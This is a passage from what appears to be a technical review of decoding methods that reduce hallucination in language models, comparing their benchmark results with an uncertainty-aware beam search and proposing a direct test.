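The clearest test of faithfulness is NQ-Swap, a dataset whose passages contain a substituted name that contradicts what the model may remember. The method raised Mistral 7B's score on it from 39.8 to 69.5 and the instruction-trained version's from 66.9 to 71.4. The results were less clear for summaries of 500 news articles, where a factual-consistency score fell from 0.993 to 0.986 for the base version of Llama 2 and rose from 0.985 to 0.987 for the chat version.

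### Contrasting two models

Uncertainty can also set the balance between two models. Lee, Park and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Contrastive Decoding*, start from a method that favours tokens a stronger "expert" model scores higher than a weaker base model does. They replace its fixed weights with weights that change at every token. If $z_E$ and $z_B$ are the two models' raw scores for a token, the combined score is

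$$2w_E z_E - w_B z_B,$$

where the weights add up to one and depend on each model's confidence.

The measure of confidence, called energy, is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the raw scores, plus a running total from earlier tokens. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a pair of Llama 2 chat models ranked the best answer first 38.0% of the time with energy, 34.9% with entropy and 28.2% with fixed weights. The larger model alone reached 37.8%, so on this measure the adaptive weights did little more than recover the accuracy lost with fixed weights. On another measure, the share of probability given to true answers, the adaptive weights raised the larger model's score from 55.7 to 66.8.

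Energy has a drawback as a measure of certainty. Adding the same constant to all of a model's raw scores changes its energy but not its probabilities. Two models with identical predictions could therefore receive different weights.

These tests provide little evidence about grounded generation, because the models answered from memory, even on biomedical questions, and the two contrasted predictions did not differ in whether they had access to a source. A version for grounded generation would have to contrast the same model's predictions with and without the passage, as CAD does.

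### Checking tokens against internal representations

Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, do not use entropy. Their program scores each candidate token by its probability and by how closely the model's internal representation of it resembles the average representation of the text so far:

$$0.6 \times \text{similarity} + 0.4 \times \text{probability}.$$

Tokens that score below 0.4 fail. A token with a similarity above 0.67 therefore passes however improbable it is.

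The program compares only the first token directly with the input. It compares later tokens with text it has already accepted, so a hallucination that fits the preceding sentence could pass easily. The program next scores whole segments, but similarity to the input counts for only 20% of that score. It then rewrites weak segments, joins the good ones into an answer, and declines to answer if the result still scores badly.

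The tests cover several sets of questions about supplied passages, including RAGTruth. The measure is F1, the overlap in words with a reference answer.

| Model | RAGTruth, model alone | RAGTruth, Token-Guard | All sets, model alone | All sets, Token-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.7 | 43.9 | 28.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.1 | 45.9 | 44.3 | 54.0 |

These gains are large, but F1 doesn't measure faithfulness, since a long answer can be fully supported and still share few words with the reference. Token-Guard also prompts the model with instructions for each question set, such as to use only the passage. Removing these prompts lowered Llama's RAGTruth score to 32.5, and removing the token scores lowered it to 27.1, so both matter. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Token-Guard reached only 15.7 on RAGTruth, compared with 32.7 for asking the model to reason step by step.

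The method also takes a lot of computation, because the model must run separately for each candidate token to produce its representation. On RAGTruth, Token-Guard generated about 18,000 tokens and took 69 seconds per question, compared with 900 tokens and 11 seconds for step-by-step reasoning.

### Changing the input when entropy rises

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Uncertainty*, studied vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They found that entropy tends to be high at words such as "because", "however" and "wait", and that invented details often follow these words. The models also attended less to the image at high-entropy tokens linked to hallucinations than at other high-entropy tokens.

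Latent entropy-aware decoding postpones the choice of a token. Normally the program picks one token and feeds its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, back into the model. When entropy rises above a reference level, the program instead feeds back an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. After "a cat on a", for example, it might blend 40% "bed", 35% "rug" and 25% "chair". When entropy drops, the program returns to single tokens.

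At the start of each uncertain phase, the method also mixes in a "visual anchor", which makes up 40% of the blend. The anchor is the average embedding of the special tokens that mark where an image begins and ends and hold its place in the input. It may prompt the model to use the image, but these embeddings are the same for every image, so the anchor contains no information about what a particular image shows.

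Even so, the anchor produced most of the gain on MMHalu, a hallucination test scored from 0 to 6. R1-Onevision-7B scored 3.52 normally, 3.59 with the blended embeddings alone and 3.80 with the anchor as well. For Vision-R1-7B, the scores were 3.64, 3.69 and 3.89. R1-Onevision's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture rose by 1.3 to 1.4 points. The method needs no second model run, and it gave shorter answers to mathematical questions than the other methods did.

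### Scoring partial texts by entailment

All of these signals are indirect, since a token can depend on the source, or draw attention to it, and still misstate it. Beam search can instead test what each candidate claims. The look-ahead method in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* uses an entailment classifier's score for each completed summary, $P_{\text{entail}}$, to replace the next token's probability $P$ with

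$$(1 - \alpha)\,P + \alpha\,P_{\text{entail}}.$$

The experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.8, so the classifier counts for four times as much as the summariser.

In one example, an article reported that the tennis player Venus Williams had been in a car accident that led to a man's death. All five summaries from ordinary beam search said that Williams had died. With $\alpha = 0.2$, all five summaries said that a man had died and that Williams was at fault or under investigation. Rescoring the original five could not have corrected the error, because they all contained it.

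The average results are much weaker. The researchers tested their method on 820 articles from each of two collections. The table compares ordinary beam search with the version of the method that human judges also evaluated. The first two metrics come from SummaC, another entailment-based check.

| Metric | XSum, beam search | XSum, entailment | CNN/DailyMail, beam search | CNN/DailyMail, entailment |
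|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.244 | 0.248 | 0.524 | 0.439 |
| SummaC-ZS | −0.358 | −0.279 | 0.137 | 0.032 |
| FactCC | 0.248 | 0.219 | 0.352 | 0.219 |

On CNN/DailyMail, scores fell on every metric. The researchers attribute this to the metrics, which they think give higher scores to summaries that copy more of the article. Four people rated the faithfulness of summaries of 50 articles on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.48 for the entailment method and 3.37 for ordinary beam search, but the researchers do not report the difference as significant.

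The method is slow because, with a width of 5, it completes and checks 50 candidates at each step. Checking less often saves time but seems to lose most of the benefit. On XSum, SummaC-ZS was −0.340 when the program checked every two, four or eight tokens, an improvement less than a quarter as large as the one in the table.

### What these methods can show about UABS

None of these studies included UABS as a baseline. The table lists what each method uses and what extra computation it needs beyond running one model.

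| Method | When it acts | Link to the source | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UABS | every token | none beyond the model's own predictions | the other ensemble members |
| CPMI | entropy above a threshold | probability with and without the source | a second language model |
| CPMI with topic keywords | entropy above a threshold | probability with the source and with its topic | a second language model |
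| Attention-guided decoding | every token, more strongly at high entropy | attention to passage tokens | a small classifier |
| Uncertainty-aware contrastive decoding | every token, with changing weights | none | a second language model |
| Token-Guard | every token | similarity to the input's representation | a run per candidate token, plus rewriting |
| Latent entropy-aware decoding | entropy above a moving reference | a generic image marker | almost none |
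| Entailment-guided beam search | every token after a minimum length | entailment from the source | completions and a classifier |

Without a direct comparison, the size of a gain in one study does not show whether the method would beat UABS. A rise of 0.76 in AlignScore on news summaries and a fall from 5.5% to 3.6% in invented objects in captions are measured on different scales. The baselines also differ, since the attention-guided method started from greedy decoding, where the UABS penalty has no effect.

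Attention-guided decoding works one token at a time and still made Mistral 7B far more likely to follow a passage that contradicted its memory. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that token-level control fails in general. But the method succeeds by favoring particular tokens that appear in the passage, so it gives no reason to think that a penalty shared by every continuation would work.

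The comparison by Chae and colleagues is the most informative about uncertainty itself, because it holds everything else fixed. Using entropy as a trigger added 0.03 or 0.21 points, depending on the correction it controlled. This suggests that uncertainty plays a minor role, at least when measured as the entropy of a single summariser. The comparison doesn't test the epistemic penalty, the most successful form of UABS on captions, because none of these methods measures disagreement within an ensemble.

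A direct test could compare ordinary beam search, the UABS penalty, a source contrast at every token, and the same contrast only where model copies disagree. All four methods would use the same five copies of BART on XSum, with the same averaged predictions and beam width. Each method would need equal tuning on articles not used in the test, and people would have to judge both faithfulness and content. Comparing the last two methods would show whether disagreement is a better trigger than entropy has been so far.
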